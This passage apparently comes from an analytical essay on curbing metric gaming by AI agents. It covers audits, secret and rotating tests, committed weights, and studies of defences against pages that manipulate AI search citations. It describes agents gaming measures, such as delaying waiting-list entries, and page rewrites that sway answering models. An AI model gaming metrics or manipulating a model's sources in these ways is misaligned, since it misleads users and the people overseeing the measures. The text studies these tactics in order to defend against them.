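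An operator that publishes the index and leaves the choice to customers can't solve this by adding random noise to the scores. In the linear model, enough noise to lower the weight customers give the index to 0.59 would raise the error to 0.41, because the noise hides quality as well as gaming.

A lower weight can be a mistake if the ability to game is itself useful. For example, the ability to prepare for an exam may also help a student at university. Frankel and Kartik consider a decision-maker who wants to predict a mixture of the natural action and gaming ability. With the settings used here, the best committed weight is above the fixed point when gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of that mixture.

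### Charging for use

LIBOR's popularity made it more tempting to manipulate, because traders could build up enormous positions in contracts that depended on it. New LIBOR contracts harmed existing users by adding to this temptation, but the people who wrote them had no reason to consider that harm. An administrator could charge new users for the harm.

In the earlier example, where a second marketplace starts hiring from the index, its mean squared error falls by 0.50 and the first marketplace's rises by 0.18. If both value accuracy equally, sharing the index is worthwhile overall. A fee equal to the first marketplace's loss would keep the second out only if the second valued accuracy less than about 36% as much as the first.

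A fee for using the index could pay for audits, but it is hard to collect because anyone who sees the ranking can copy it. An operator funded by the fees also earns more by admitting more users, even when this makes the index worse, so someone else would have to set the price.

### Secrecy, rotation, audits and several metrics

Companies find it harder to game a metric if they don't know how it works. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends secrecy when people understand the goal well enough to pursue it without knowing the metric, as pupils can study a subject without seeing the exam questions. But companies can gradually work out a secret metric by observing which agents it rewards. Managers may also leak it if the results affect their own careers. Secrecy also makes it hard for a company to tell whether the operator scored its agent fairly.

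Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks secret metrics work better if the administrator uses them once and then changes them. Changing the metric also replaces test items that developers have learned about through repeated submissions. However, somebody has to keep writing and checking new tests, and scores from different tests are harder to compare. Manheim also points out that people who know what types of questions usually come up still have an unfair advantage.

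The operator could also wait until the agents have done their work and then choose at random which of several tests will count. If it picks one of four tests, an agent that can game only one of them gains on average a quarter of what it would if that test always counted. Random choice reduces favouritism if the operator fixes the procedure beforehand. But randomly chosen weights reflect the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and companies may resent losing work because of a draw. Choosing the weights by judgement after seeing the results would be easier to abuse, so Manheim suggests leaving that choice to an uninvolved third party.

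Using several tests also helps if each requires a different trick. Suppose the operator averages four tests that are perfectly accurate without gaming, and agents' abilities to game them are independent. If agents must also game each test separately, the average explains more than 98% of the variance in quality. If a single trick, such as recognising any test task, works on all four, the share stays at 68%. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils can cheat on every test. But the administrator has to study how people could game each new test, and agents' developers may find it harder to know what to improve.

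Random audits can correct scores even without fines. Suppose the operator picks a fifth of the agents at random after they have done their work, has accountants check their work thoroughly, and publishes the results in place of their scores. Gaming then helps an agent only 80% of the time, so agents do less of it. In the linear model, the scores of unaudited agents explain 74% of the variance in quality, up from 68% without audits. The average error across all agents falls from 0.32 to 0.21.

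The operator doesn't have to show that anyone cheated, so it avoids the mistaken fines that made sanctions costly for honest agents. But it has to pay for the accountants, and the calculation assumes they measure quality perfectly, which is unrealistic for work like tax advice.

Manheim also suggests using a metric as a minimum standard rather than a target to maximise. An operator could share work evenly among all agents that score above 80, which would remove the reward for raising a score from 85 to 95. Agents just below 80 would still have a strong reason to game the metric, and those safely above it would have less reason to improve.

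### Rewarding substance in AI search

The remedies above mostly make gaming less rewarding. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, also tried to make honest improvement more rewarding. They simulated an AI search service that cites web pages in its answers, and page owners who repeatedly rewrite their pages to get cited more often. With an ordinary defence, which warned the model about manipulation, the pages accumulated unsupported claims over five rounds.

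Their mechanism compares each rewritten page with its earlier version. It raises the page's suspicion score if the changes fit known patterns of manipulation, and lowers it, up to a limit, for each fact that the earlier version supports and the new one makes more prominent. A page about earphones would get a lower score for emphasising their eight-hour battery life, but not for adding that they are "industry-leading". The service then moves the less suspicious pages towards the top of the list that the model reads, without removing any.

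The table shows results for shopping queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the answering model.

| Defence | Share of the rewritten pages' visibility that it removed | Visibility compared with the original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the model | 2.7% | −2.0% |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewarding supported facts | 14.4% | +2.2% |

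Xu and colleagues add the two columns to get an overall score. Their mechanism scored highest in all nine combinations of three query collections and three models, averaging 12.1 percentage points more than the next best defence.

This score is a poor measure of success, however, because a defence that made gaming completely ineffective would score about zero. If rewriting doesn't make a page more visible, whatever the defence then removes adds to the first column and subtracts the same amount from the second. The figures in the table imply that rewriting raised visibility by about 1% at most under the other three defences, before the service applied them, compared with about 19% under the new mechanism.

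Direct ratings of quality are better evidence, and they show smaller gains. A language model judge gave the rewritten pages an average of 0.760 out of 1 under the new mechanism and 0.741 under the next best defence. It rated the search service's answers at 0.520 and 0.515, respectively. The new mechanism's largest lead among the five aspects of page quality was in factual accuracy (0.820 compared with 0.788). When Xu and colleagues told the page owners about the rule, the mechanism's overall score fell but stayed well above the ordinary warning's.

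When an attacker invented claims and also created a web page to support them, a checker that relied on that page missed many of the false claims. Xu and colleagues therefore check a new version of a page only against the old one. But the seller usually wrote the old version too, so a false battery life in the first version could earn credit in the second. New pages can't earn any credit because they have no earlier version.

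A rewritten page can also manipulate a search service while staying true to the original. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that checking facts gives little protection against such rewrites because they use statistics, citations and an authoritative tone much as good pages do. They trained a ranking model to place optimised pages below the originals, and gave the answering model written guidance on choosing sources. Across seven attack methods and five answering models, the average attack success rate fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the models still used 94.1% of the legitimate evidence. However, training a ranker to prefer originals could also discourage honest owners from making their pages clearer.

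### Shared goals and shared rules

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues propose steering whole markets of AI agents rather than a single metric. They expect such markets to develop at speeds and scales beyond direct human oversight, and argue that people should design them deliberately. They propose a "mission economy" to coordinate agents around a collective goal, and discuss auctions for allocating resources fairly and infrastructure for trust and accountability. The paper offers a framework but doesn't test whether missions would change agents' behaviour.

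A market that pays agents to advance a mission needs a measure of progress, and agents can game that as well. Suppose a city rewards agents for shortening hospital waiting lists. The agents could shorten the recorded wait by adding patients to the list later. It matters more that a measure is hard to game when more agents are coordinated through it. The accountability infrastructure could help by making it harder for a company to abandon an agent's record and start again under a new name.

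Some remedies can work without any agreement among the measured agents. Weighting ratings by the price of the job makes false evidence expensive even for an agent that cares only about its own score. Secret tests can also work without the companies' cooperation, but they make self-governance harder, because companies can't enforce rules about tests they know nothing about.

Audits can complement self-governance by revealing gaming that the companies can't see. If the operator published audited quality next to the original scores, the companies would have better evidence for deciding whom to warn or suspend.

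A committed weight is useful whether or not the companies cooperate, and it makes cooperation easier. Suppose they retaliate as Hu's two sellers do, by gaming forever once anyone starts. Without a commitment, the average agent gains 0.50 by gaming first and then loses 0.23 in every later period, so it refrains only if it values the next period at least 68% as much as this one. If the operator fixes the weight at 0.59, the initial gain and the loss in each later period are both 0.17, and the threshold drops to 50%.

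The companies may also respond better to penalties they have chosen themselves, as the groups in Ostrom's experiments did. The operator could let the companies decide on penalties and hear appeals, while it kept control of the tests, the scoring and the choice of auditors.
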